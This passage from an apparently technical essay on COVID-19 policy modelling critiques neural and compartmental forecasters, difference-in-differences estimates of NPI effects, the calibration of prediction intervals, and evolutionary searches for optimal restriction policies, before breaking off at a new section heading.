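One early neural forecaster is an extreme case of the overlap problem. Hu, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting and Evaluating Multiple Interventions for COVID-19 Worldwide*, trained a small network on daily new cases in 152 countries from 20 January to 16 March 2020. The network's inputs were the latest case counts and one number for the strength of a country's public health response. Hu and colleagues set this number to 1 for China, whose measures they regarded as complete, and to 0 for every other country.

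They then forecast the world's cumulative cases one to five days ahead from 12 March and reported average errors of up to about 2.5%. Relying on this accuracy, they used the network to compare dates for a complete intervention everywhere.

| Complete intervention begins | Predicted total of cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1 week after 16 March | 1,530,276 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,522,982 |
| 3 weeks after | 29,313,739 |
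| 4 weeks after | 255,392,154 |

The errors look small because most of a cumulative total is already known when the forecast is made. On 16 March, the one-day forecast missed the total of 170,568 cases by 6,636, or 3.9%, but that error equals 44% of the 14,950 new cases reported worldwide that day. The average error of 0.34% for five days ahead comes from a single forecast. Hu and colleagues also report that the network estimated the peak of China's epidemic better than an SEIR model did, but that peak, on 5 February, was already in the network's training data.

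Even perfect short-term forecasts would not support the contrast between 1.5 million and 255 million cases. The forecasts tested the network with China at 1 and every other country at 0, but the scenarios change countries such as Italy or Brazil from 0 to 1, a change that no country in the data made. The input is effectively a label for China, so any effect the network learns for it combines China's lockdowns with everything else that set the country apart in those weeks, including its earlier outbreak and its testing practices. Cases also fell where the input was 0, since South Korea's new cases peaked on 29 February and then declined. A network without the input might have forecast those five days just as well.

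Most of the difference between early and late intervention comes from compound growth. The latest intervention produces 167 times as many cases as the earliest, about what three more weeks of growth at 28% a day would produce. Hu and colleagues were right that delay is dangerous while cases are growing quickly, but that conclusion doesn't require a neural network. The network was supposed to add an estimate of how many cases would follow a complete intervention, and the data contained one example of such an intervention.

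Some of the country figures are impossible. With a four-week delay, the network predicts 1.57 million cases in Iceland, which has about 360,000 inhabitants, and 9.8 million in Switzerland, which has fewer than 9 million. The network has no equation for the number of people left to infect, so its predicted cases can exceed the population. The predicted deaths are 3.5% of the predicted cases in every scenario, so they add no further evidence.

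### Comparing places with and without an order

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by difference-in-differences. They take the change in an outcome in places that introduced the policy and subtract the change in places that did not. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The subtraction removes permanent differences between places, which is why the method is popular for studying wages or prices.

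Cases in an epidemic do not normally follow parallel trends. Suppose that region A has had 1,000 cases and region B 100, and both totals double every week. Region A introduces a policy that does nothing. A week later it has 1,000 more cases and region B has 100 more, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the policy's effect is 900 extra cases.

Taking logarithms solves the problem at this stage, because both totals have doubled, but it fails later, when the regions have different shares of people left to infect. Suppose 30% of region A and 3% of region B have been infected. With the contact rate of 0.6 and recovery rate of 0.2 per day from the earlier examples, infections grow at 0.22 a day in A and 0.38 in B, and the useless policy appears to have slowed the epidemic. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes more generally that trends which are parallel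 for a quantity need not be parallel for its logarithm.

Callaway and Li simulated epidemics in 250 places with 1,000 inhabitants each and a policy that had no effect. Difference-in-differences estimated that the policy had prevented about three cases per place when the places with the policy had their first cases earlier on average, and that it had caused about three when they had their first cases later. With a larger gap between the two groups' first cases, the estimated effect was statistically significant in 44% of simulations, and in 95% when the number of places rose to 1,000.

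Callaway and Li instead compare places that had the same number of infectious and susceptible people just before the policy began. In a compartmental model with the same contact rate everywhere, these numbers determine the expected course of the epidemic, so matched places would have had the same expected epidemic without the policy. Callaway and Li estimate both the probability that a place adopts the policy and the cases it would have had without it. The estimated effect of the policy is correct in large samples if either of these estimates is. In their simulations, this method had almost no bias.

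They then applied both approaches to shelter-in-place orders in US states between 10 March and 1 May 2020. Difference-in-differences gave a large reduction in cases when they used logarithms and allowed each state its own trend. Without those trends, the estimated effect was an increase in cases, which they consider unreasonable. Newer versions of the method, designed for policies that start at different times, gave increases even with the trends. The usual check, whether the groups had followed parallel trends before the orders, could not identify the better version, because every version passed or came very close.

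Callaway and Li compared states with similar epidemics and found small reductions that were not statistically significant. They had to drop 14 states, including New York and California, for which they could find no reasonable comparison, so the estimate leaves out some of the places where an order was likely to matter most. The method also requires that no unrecorded, lasting difference between places affects transmission. Matching on the epidemic is not enough if people in some states mix more than in others for reasons that population density, age and similar data do not capture.

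A temporary policy causes another problem. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (2021) notes that even a one-off change in the infection rate alters the epidemic curve in every later period. In the growth-rate example, a four-week policy that cuts weekly growth by 0.3 leaves 70% fewer cases than there would otherwise have been. The weeks after the policy ends start from this lower level, so a model that predicts case numbers from the policy currently in force would associate the low counts with having no policy.

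### How far estimates survive a change of model

One response to these problems is to estimate the same effects in many ways and see which results persist, as Brauner and colleagues did for the first wave. After finding wrong dates in several public datasets, they had two researchers independently record each country's measures. Their model uses both cases and deaths. It applies the transmission-rate formula to the reproduction number, R, but each country has its own starting value, and the effect of a measure can vary between countries. They repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions and classed each effect as small (a reduction in R below 17.5%), moderate or large (above 35%).

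| Measure | Estimated reduction in R | 95% interval | Most common class in the 206 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings of at most 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% | Moderate in 81% |
| Gatherings of at most 100 | 34% | 12 to 52% | Moderate in 66% |
| Gatherings of at most 10 | 42% | 17 to 60% | Large in 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% | Moderate in 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | Moderate in 98% |
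| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | Large in 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | Small in 96% |

The 13% for a stay-at-home order need not contradict the 81% that Flaxman and colleagues attributed to lockdown. Brauner and colleagues estimate what the order added when the other measures were already in force, and they point out that the earlier figure includes the effects of several measures. Their larger dataset also made it easier to separate the effects of different measures, because for an average pair it had 504 days, counted across countries, on which one measure was in force without the other.

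Sharma and colleagues compared eight model structures under more than 600 conditions. Six of the models allow the growth of infections to vary randomly from day to day for reasons other than the recorded measures. This transmission noise can account for the effects of a hot week or greater public caution, provided that their timing is unrelated to the measures. The models without it, including one with the structure that Flaxman and colleagues used, made worse predictions for countries they had not been fitted to and were more sensitive to missing factors. The broad pattern of estimated effects was consistent across the six models with noise.

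Both studies tested for unrecorded influences by hiding one measure at a time from the model, and the estimates for the other measures changed little. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the results would probably be less stable if a hidden factor had a larger effect than the measures or coincided with them more closely. Public caution in March 2020 may well have been such a factor, given how far travel had fallen in states without orders. Models that all attribute a fall in transmission to the listed measures can agree closely and still be wrong in the same way. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their estimates as causal.

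The same reservation applies to agreement between different kinds of model. School closure ranks first in Google's hybrid, and Miikkulainen and colleagues find that school and workplace closures matter most in their simulations. Brauner and colleagues also find a large combined effect for closing schools and universities. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods made unrelated errors, because all three rely on records from the same pandemic, in which many governments closed schools just as the public became alarmed.

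Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19*, applied Brauner and colleagues' model and two versions of difference-in-differences to the 500 US counties with the most infections, from March to August 2020. Brauner and colleagues' model estimated that closing schools cut R by 67% (interval 65% to 70%), but neither version of difference-in-differences found a statistically significant effect.

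Part of the explanation is that people in different counties changed their behaviour at the same time. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, government measures alone accounted for 22% of the variation in time spent at home. Adding an indicator for each day, which captures changes common to all counties, raised this to 66%. These changes tended to coincide with the measures, so a model that omits them will attribute some of their effect to the measures.

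Liu and colleagues conclude that difference-in-differences is probably more reliable. They avoid the most serious part of Callaway and Li's objection by comparing logarithms of R instead of numbers of cases, since a policy that cuts R by a given percentage lowers its logarithm by the same amount everywhere. But the method removes whatever happened in all counties on the same days. US states closed their schools within about two weeks of each other in March 2020, so the method may have removed much of the real effect of closing schools along with the effect of shared caution. Orders may also have made people in neighbouring counties more careful, which would shrink the estimates further. The 67% estimate is almost certainly too high, since the same kind of model gave 38% for schools and universities together across 41 countries. A finding of no effect is probably too low, and the data do not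 determine where between them the true effect is.

Many studies of COVID-19 policies did much less checking than these. Sharma and colleagues found that most earlier studies of NPIs did not report how well their models predicted held-out data, and that many mentioned no validation at all. Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, systematically reviewed the design of such studies and the strength of their evidence. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* describes large-scale evaluations as mostly observational comparisons of whole populations, open to bias from unmeasured influences, simultaneous policy changes and trends over time. Fadlallah, El‐Jardali and colleagues, in *The effects of public health and social measures*, combined the results of many systematic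 reviews and found mostly low-certainty evidence that the measures, especially in combination, may reduce transmission.

A neural forecaster's additional parameters do not remove these weaknesses. It is trained on the same kind of observational data, usually without any attempt to identify comparable places, and its developers rarely test whether the policy effects it learns hold under a different model.

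### What transmission equations can and cannot fix

A compartmental model has the same problem if its policy effects come from data. In the growth-rate example, a modeller who fits one baseline contact rate to both calm periods and surges will wrongly conclude that the policy raises transmission, just as the naive network did. A model with a separate baseline for each outbreak can recover the correct effect from the fall in growth from 0.5 to 0.2. This assumes that growth would have stayed at 0.5 without the policy. If people become more cautious at the same time as a mandate takes effect, the same assumption triples the estimated effect of the mandate.

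The equations cannot separate the effect of caution from that of mandates, because both lower the contact rate and any division of the reduction between them produces the same number of infections.

Because a compartmental model tracks how many people are still susceptible, it can separate a slowdown caused by immunity from the effect of a policy, provided that its estimate of past infections is about right. For the same reason, it cannot predict more infections than there are people in the population, unless people can be reinfected. It also represents a policy as a change in growth that affects cases and deaths after a known delay, which helps to distinguish the effect of a restriction from that of a sudden change in testing.

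Perhaps the most useful assumption is that the contact rate depends on contacts, which researchers can measure without case counts. Contact surveys before and after an order, in places with and without one, can help show how much of the change in contacts is due to the order. In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues assumed the effects of policies instead of estimating them from records of past COVID-19 policies, so confounding in such records could not bias these effects, although they could still be wrong.

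Callaway and Li's method needs fewer assumptions than a full epidemic model, but it estimates only what a policy did in the places that adopted it. They acknowledge that approaches closer to a full epidemic model can be useful for evaluating policies that nobody implemented.

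## Calibration on observed and on hypothetical policies

A biased estimate of a policy's effect does less harm if its interval is wide enough to include the true effect. Developers of epidemic models usually check the coverage of their intervals, but they can do so only for policies that governments adopted.

### Where the width of an interval comes from

In a stochastic compartmental model, which simulates chance as well as average rates, much of the width of the forecast interval comes from uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose the data are consistent with a daily growth rate in cases between 0.03 and 0.07. The modeller draws many values from that range, runs the equations with each, and reports the spread of the results. Over four weeks, 1,000 weekly cases grow to between 2,300 and 7,100.

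The rest comes from chance. The program randomly draws the number of people who move from one compartment to the next, instead of moving an exact fraction. With 20 infectious people and a contact rate of 0.2 a day, the average is four new infections a day, but two or six would be common. With 20,000 infectious people the average is 4,000, give or take about 60, so chance matters much less in a large epidemic. Reported cases vary more than infections do, and a model meant to cover them must allow for that noise as well.

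A neural forecaster normally returns a single number, so its developers have to add the prediction interval. They can train the network to output several quantiles of the outcome. For the 95th percentile, training penalizes underprediction 19 times as heavily per case as overprediction, so the output rises until only about 5% of outcomes exceed it. Developers can also train an ensemble of networks from different random weights, or combine quite different models, and use the spread of the forecasts. A third method leaves the network unchanged and fits a second model to its past errors (residuals).

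None of these methods automatically accounts for the model being wrong. Parameter uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not the equations are right. After ten weeks of steady growth, a model with a constant contact rate will have a narrow interval for the next month. If the government closes schools on Monday, growth will change and the outcome may fall far outside that interval. Predictions from the networks in an ensemble tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, which is a useful warning, but if the networks have all learned from the same records that closures accompany surges, they will all predict the wrong effect. Residuals include a wrong model's past errors, so a residual model can allow for such errors as long as future ones are similar, which there is good reason to doubt under a new policy.

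### RIO: a model of the predictor's errors

Miikkulainen and colleagues chose the residual method for the Cognizant predictor. Their technique, RIO, fits a Gaussian process to the network's errors on the training data. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown quantity at a new point from its values at similar points, and its uncertainty grows as similar points become scarcer. For a new example it gives

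mean error = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹e

variance = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here e is the list of past errors, K holds the similarity between every pair of training examples, k holds the similarity between the new example and each training example, k₀ is the new example's similarity to itself, σ² is the noise in the errors, and I is the identity matrix. RIO adds the mean error to the network's predicted growth ratio, which corrects the forecast slightly, and uses the variance to draw an interval around the result.

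The variance formula limits how much uncertainty RIO can report for an unprecedented policy. If the new example resembles nothing in the records, every entry of k is close to zero and the variance approaches its maximum, k₀. With the usual measures of similarity, k₀ is a constant that the program fits to past errors. The interval for an untried policy is then only about as wide as the network's errors under familiar policies would justify.

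RIO also measures similarity by the internal states of the two LSTMs and the network's prediction, not by the policies themselves. If training has set the weights on a measure to about zero, switching that measure on or off barely changes the forecast or its interval. The interval then doesn't reflect the possibility that the network has missed the measure's effect.

Miikkulainen and colleagues tested RIO on growth ratios one day ahead.

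| Days | Average error without RIO | Average error with RIO | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 68% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0319 | 0.0312 | 95.2% | 92.1% | 75.6% |
| Test | 0.0338 | 0.0337 | 92.9% | 89.9% | 71.0% |

Coverage on the test days is close to the stated levels, but the conditions were favourable. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Miikkulainen and colleagues removed the earliest ten days of usable data in each country, left out days with a growth ratio above 2, and kept only the 17 of the 30 most affected countries that the network predicted best. Reliable intervals mattered most for the 13 countries they excluded.

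Miikkulainen and colleagues picked 14 test days at random from each country's record and trained on the rest, so a typical test day had training days on both sides. Growth ratios for consecutive days also come from seven-day averages that share most of their reports. The Gaussian process could therefore use the network's errors from just before and just after a test day, whereas a forecaster working in real time has only the earlier errors.

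A policy recommendation needs forecasts that cover months rather than one day. To get intervals for these forecasts, the program repeats the day-by-day rollout 100 times, drawing the growth ratios at random from RIO's distribution each time, and uses the spread of the 100 simulated epidemics. Miikkulainen and colleagues published no coverage figures for these rollouts. Their plots show the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which would miss half of all outcomes even if it were perfectly calibrated.

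The rollouts treat much of the error as fresh noise each day, and such errors largely cancel. If daily errors are normally distributed, an average error of 0.034 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.042. Over 180 days, independent errors of that size put 95% of the simulated case counts within a factor of three of the central forecast. But a mistake about a policy's effect has the same sign every day, so it accumulates. An error of only 0.01 in the growth ratio changes the final count sixfold, well outside that range. The real rollouts may be somewhat wider, because each draw also enters the case history and can influence later days.

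The plotted bands were narrow for strict policies and widened over time for lenient ones, which Miikkulainen and colleagues attributed to the shortage of data on countries that had lifted restrictions. Part of the widening would occur with any amount of data, because the same error in the growth ratio has a larger effect when there are more cases. The width of a band is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a policy is understood.

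The paper used the predictor to estimate what would have happened in the United Kingdom if the mild recommendations of 16 March 2020 had stayed in place, and what would have happened if schools had closed that day. The plot omits the uncertainty estimates, which the caption describes as "unreliable in this case". The paper nevertheless suggests, based on these forecasts, that early action might have controlled the epidemic without a full lockdown. An interval was especially necessary here because the policies were hypothetical and the epidemic was at an early stage.

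### Two models with the same equations

The RIO study did not include a compartmental model, so its results cannot show whether one would have had better intervals. In November 2026, Rama and colleagues compared a neural and a mechanistic model under nearly equal conditions. Both models use the same SEIRD equations (SEIR with a compartment for deaths) with the same fixed parameters, and both receive the same data each week.

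Rama and colleagues trained the neural model, a physics-informed network, once on simulated epidemics with 1,089 combinations of R₀ and reporting delay, with a penalty for departing from the SEIRD equations. The trained network is a fast substitute for solving those equations. Each week, a statistical search finds the parameter values that best fit the data so far, and the network uses them to forecast the next four weeks. The mechanistic model simulates the same compartments with random draws and keeps the parameter values whose simulated epidemics come closest to the data.

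The comparison covered two synthetic epidemics, with R₀ values of 1.5 and 2.0, and weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The baseline predicted that the next weeks would match the latest one and based its intervals on the size of past weekly changes. The table shows the weighted interval score (WIS) relative to this baseline, so values below 1 indicate a better score than the baseline's.

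| Epidemic | Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, R₀ = 1.5 | Network | 0.22 | 34% | 55% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.19 | 81% | 100% |
| | Baseline | 1 | 33% | 58% |
| Synthetic, R₀ = 2.0 | Network | 0.13 | 21% | 32% |
| | Mechanistic | 0.09 | 96% | 100% |
| | Baseline | 1 | 41% | 59% |
| London, 2020 | Network | 2.63 | 8% | 39% |
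| | Mechanistic | 3.88 | 18% | 44% |
| | Baseline | 1 | 62% | 79% |

On the synthetic epidemics, both models had the right equations and forecast far better than the baseline, but the network's intervals were much too narrow and the other model's were too wide. The network estimated R₀ to within about 1% of the true value, but its forecast for each set of parameters is a smooth curve, so the spread of its forecasts reflects only uncertainty about the parameters.

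The search's weighting of the data probably made matters worse, as Rama and colleagues suggest. The search assumes Poisson noise, which has a standard deviation of 100 at 10,000 weekly infections. The synthetic data had a standard deviation of about 1,000 at that level, so the search treated the counts as about ten times more precise than they were. The network's intervals also left out the noise in future counts.

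The mechanistic model's intervals were too wide, and early in the epidemic their upper limits could reach four to six times the number of infections that followed. Rama and colleagues point to the model's random draws, which the network lacks. The broad range of parameter values accepted in calibration probably contributed more, because these epidemics began with 1,000 infected people, enough for chance to largely average out. The intervals achieved complete coverage, but a hospital cannot plan well for a range that runs to six times the eventual demand.

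In London, the network's errors were 2.5 to 2.9 times the baseline's across four measures, and the mechanistic model's were 3.6 to 5.0 times. Neither model had information on policies or mobility, and both assumed a constant contact rate while the city went into lockdown. As deaths rose and peaked, the forecasts were about twice too high one week ahead and four to seven times too high three or four weeks ahead. Rama and colleagues attribute the low coverage mainly to forecasts in the wrong place, not to narrow intervals. The random draws that gave the mechanistic model full coverage on synthetic data could not compensate for leaving out the lockdown.

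By July, both models estimated R₀ at about 1.6 and Rₜ at about 0.7. The ratio Rₜ/R₀ gives the share of Londoners still susceptible, about 45%. Because the models assumed a constant contact rate, they could attribute the fall in deaths only to immunity, although restrictions and caution had at least partly caused it. It is hard to believe that 55% of the city had already caught the virus, and such an estimate makes lifting restrictions look safer than it is.

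When Rama and colleagues fitted the models to only the latest five weeks, coverage of the network's 90% intervals rose from 39% to 62%, probably because data from before the lockdown no longer affected the fit. Coverage for the mechanistic model fell to 36%. They describe the study as a comparison of two particular implementations, and the London data cover only one wave, so it does not show which kind of model is better in general. It does show that a model can have accurate forecasts and full coverage when its assumptions hold, then lose both when a policy it omits changes the epidemic.

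### What the Forecast Hub recorded

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a much larger sample. Its organisers, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected forecasts before the outcomes occurred. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths in US states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. The table shows eight of these models. The baseline is again a forecast of no change, and the ensemble combines all eligible models.

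| Model | Kind | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Compartmental | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Neural | 0.75 | 41% | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic | 0.77 | 37% | 71% |
| IHME-SEIR | Compartmental | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| DeepGLEAM | Mechanistic, with neural correction | 0.83 | 70% | 91% |
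| Baseline | No change | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Compartmental | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |

Model type did not determine calibration. The best individual model in the study was compartmental, but so was one whose 95% intervals missed more than two-thirds of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues found both mechanistic and mostly statistical models among the top performers, and extra data such as mobility did not guarantee accuracy. DeepGLEAM uses a neural network to correct the output of the GLEAM simulation. Its 95% intervals had better coverage than GLEAM's, but its 50% intervals were too wide and its overall score was slightly worse. This comparison is rough because the two did not forecast exactly the same weeks.

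Only the ensemble came close to the stated coverage for both intervals. However, Cramer and colleagues' averages hide poor performance when accuracy matters most. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan, at least 95% did, but the intervals were very wide.

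Case forecasts were worse than death forecasts. Deaths follow cases by weeks, so recent case counts help forecast deaths, but ordinary surveillance data contain no such early signal for cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter wave of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, reported cases lay outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

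One model, LNQ-ens1, kept its coverage at 90% or more for counties, states and the whole country. It combined three machine-learning models with weights that its team adjusted by hand every week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so what its coverage would have been in the two hardest periods is unknown. Lopez and colleagues could not determine which features made the models accurate, because the teams described their methods too briefly and kept changing them.

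Average coverage can hide a complete failure at turning points. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in ordinary weeks but miss every outcome in the one week in twenty that follows a change of policy. Its overall coverage is about 90%, the same as the ensemble's in Cramer and colleagues' table. Epidemics also turn for reasons other than policy, such as new variants and immunity, but weeks in which behaviour or restrictions change are the part of the forecast record most relevant to the minister's question. Only 7 of the 28 models of deaths, and 3 of the 26 models of cases, assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

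### Forecasting models written by AI

Forecasting has improved since then, partly because AI systems now write forecasting software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes ERA, a system in which a large language model writes a program, a test scores its forecasts, and a search procedure selects which versions to develop further. In a test on the 2024–25 season, ERA's COVID-19 hospital forecasts had an average WIS 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's.

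That advantage came from revised data. Hospitals report late and correct earlier figures, so the numbers available on the day of a forecast differ from the final ones. The CDC's ensemble had only the numbers available that day, while ERA's retrospective forecasts used the final ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the latest data point was later revised. Where it changed by at most 1%, the two were equally good. Where it changed by more than a quarter, ERA's score was 31% better. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of the total difference.

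Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, then ran a revised version in real time, without access to corrected data, during the 2025–26 US season for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). It combines several of the programs that the system writes instead of choosing the best one. It matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leader board for all three diseases. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers influenza forecasts from academic, industry and government teams. Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model ranked first for hospital admissions.

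Calibration still varies among recent models, with some overconfident and others underconfident. Influpaint, a neural forecaster, treats an influenza season as an image with weeks on one axis and places on the other, and fills in the missing weeks. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) reports that Influpaint's real-time forecasts for 2024–25 were highly accurate but somewhat overconfident. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that the 95% intervals for forecasts 28 days ahead covered between 97.7% and 99.6% of outcomes in the country's 2025 season. These intervals were wider than necessary.

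Turning points also remain hard to forecast. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026), forecasts from a group of models were well calibrated overall, but many predicted a flat curve that turned down too early, for example in late January instead of mid-February.

Governments did not close schools or impose lockdowns on the scale of 2020 in any of these seasons, so the newest forecasters earned their rankings while policy hardly varied. A high rank is good evidence that a model can help a hospital plan for next month's admissions, but it gives almost no information about what the model would predict if a government closed schools.

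### A well-calibrated forecast of the wrong thing

The growth-rate example from the discussion of confounding shows how much coverage can differ between observed and hypothetical policies. In calm periods there is no policy and cases grow at 0.1 a week. In surges the government always imposes a policy, which cuts growth from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose each week's growth also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A model whose only input is the policy learns the average growth with and without the policy and the size of the error, and gives 90% intervals that extend 0.08 on either side of its forecast.

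| Situation | Model's 90% interval for growth | Range containing 90% of true outcomes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period, no policy | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 90% |
| Surge, policy in force | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 90% |
| Surge, policy lifted | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0% |

Every outcome in the records belongs to one of the first two rows, so the model will be perfectly calibrated in any test on past data, or on future data while the government behaves as before. These tests don't cover the third row, which is the one that matters to a minister who is thinking of lifting the policy.

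Forecast scores can even discourage teams from reporting their full uncertainty. To include growth of 0.5 without a policy, the model's interval would have to extend 0.4 on either side of its forecast, five times as far as it does now. In calm periods that interval would cover almost every outcome, and the WIS would penalise its width each week. A team that wants to rank well in a forecasting contest therefore has a reason to leave out the uncertainty that a policymaker most needs to see.

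A policymaker also needs an interval for the difference between two policies, which the separate intervals do not give. Suppose that between 500 and 1,500 people are infectious today, and that cases will stay level under one policy and double under another. The forecasts are 500 to 1,500 and 1,000 to 3,000. They overlap, yet the second policy certainly leads to twice as many cases, because both forecasts start from the same unknown number. Overlapping intervals, such as those that Arık and colleagues reported for Google's hybrid, therefore do not by themselves mean that the effect of a policy is in doubt. Conversely, uncertainty about what a policy does may barely widen the forecast for the policy in force and still account for most of the uncertainty in the difference.

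A compartmental modeller can include uncertainty about a policy's effect by drawing that effect from a range, like any other parameter. In an earlier example, 1,000 infectious people became about 11,000 after sixty days if a policy cut transmission by 60%, and about 300 if it cut transmission by 70%. A modeller who cannot tell which cut is right should give an interval that includes both. That interval is wide, and its coverage depends on whether the modeller chose the right range for the cut. Scenario projections, including those of the US Scenario Modeling Hub, depend on such choices too. A neural forecaster has no equivalent parameter unless its designers build one in. Even if its intervals had good coverage under the restrictions that governments imposed, they might not cover the outcome of a policy that nobody has tried.

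## Searching for the best policy inside a model

An official can compare a model's forecasts for five or ten policies, while a computer can compare them for tens of thousands. Many of those policies have never been tried by any government, and forecasts are least reliable for these. In the spring of 2020, Miikkulainen and colleagues automated this search for COVID-19 restrictions using a method called evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription (ESP). The surrogate is the predictor, which takes the place of the real epidemic during the search.

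### Evolving a policy network

The prescriptor is also a small neural network, with fewer than a thousand weights. Its input is the growth ratios of the past 21 days. Its eight outputs, scaled and rounded, are the levels at which to set the eight NPIs that day. Ordinary training needs examples of correct answers, and nobody knows the best policy for any country on any day. The program therefore improves the weights by selection:

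1. It creates 250 prescriptors with random weights.
2. It lets each one set policy for 180 simulated days in the 20 countries with the most deaths. Each day the predictor forecasts the next growth ratio under the chosen policy, and the prescriptor uses that forecast to choose the next day's policy.
3. It gives each prescriptor two scores, the average number of predicted new cases and the average sum of the eight policy levels, which can be at most 23. Lower is better for both.
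4. It copies the best 6% into the next generation and fills the other places with offspring of the best 20%. A child takes each weight from one of its two parents at random, and the program then multiplies about a fifth of the weights by random numbers close to 1.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 110 generations.

The run took about 72 hours on one computer. It involved up to 27,500 evaluations of a prescriptor and about 100 million one-day forecasts.

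With two scores, usually no single prescriptor is best on both. One prescriptor dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The prescriptors that no other dominates form the Pareto front, and each is a different compromise between cases and restrictions. Miikkulainen and colleagues picked 20 along the front for a person to choose from. For Italy on 18 May 2020, the strictest kept all eight NPIs at their maximum. The mildest lifted all of them, and predicted cases rose steeply. One from the middle lifted most NPIs but kept schools and workplaces closed, and predicted cases fell almost as fast as under the full set.

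The prescriptor receives no information about the number of cases, the size of the population or the supply of hospital beds. It therefore gives the same recommendation to a country with ten cases a day and one with 10,000 if their cases have grown at the same rate. The person choosing from the front has to allow for the difference.

In the full ESP method, users then apply the best prescriptor in the real world, add the results to the training data and retrain the predictor. Developers had earlier used ESP to grow plants and design e-commerce websites, where they could test its recommendations. Miikkulainen and colleagues had to omit this stage for COVID-19 because no government was using the system. An error in the predictor could therefore go uncorrected through all 110 generations, and selection could even favour prescriptors that scored well because of it.

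### Why the winning policy disappoints

Suppose 100 policies would each lead to exactly 1,000 cases, and a model estimates each outcome with a random error whose standard deviation is 100 cases. A search for the policy with the fewest cases will pick the lowest estimate, which will be about 750 on average. The chosen policy will seem to prevent a quarter of the cases, but it is no better than the others. Searching more of these policies would increase the apparent gain, while the real gain would still be zero.

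| Policies searched | Average predicted cases for the chosen policy | True cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 846 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 749 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 676 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 615 | 1,000 |

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It also biases a search towards policies with little data. Suppose that governments have already tried a policy that leads to 900 cases, and that the model's estimate for it is usually within 20 of the truth. The 100 untried alternatives still lead to 1,000 cases, with errors of around 100. At least one of those 100 estimates will almost certainly be lower than the estimate for the tried policy. The search will then recommend an untried policy that leads to 100 more cases than the tried one.

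A real predictor's errors are correlated across plans. If it overestimates the effect of closing schools, it does so in every plan that closes them, so there are far fewer separate chances for a lucky error than there are plans. But an evolutionary search exploits each error more fully, because plans that include the overestimated measure score well and pass it on to their offspring. The Cognizant predictor is constrained so that a stricter policy never raises the next day's predicted growth, which rules out some errors that a search could exploit. The constraint does not correct errors in how much each measure achieves, and those errors help determine which measures the search keeps.

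Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that prescriptors could use the predictor's uncertainty estimates to make safer decisions. The intervals in their work would be a weak basis for this, because the width of an interval for an untried policy depends on the predictor's errors under familiar policies.

### Schools, workplaces and alternate weeks

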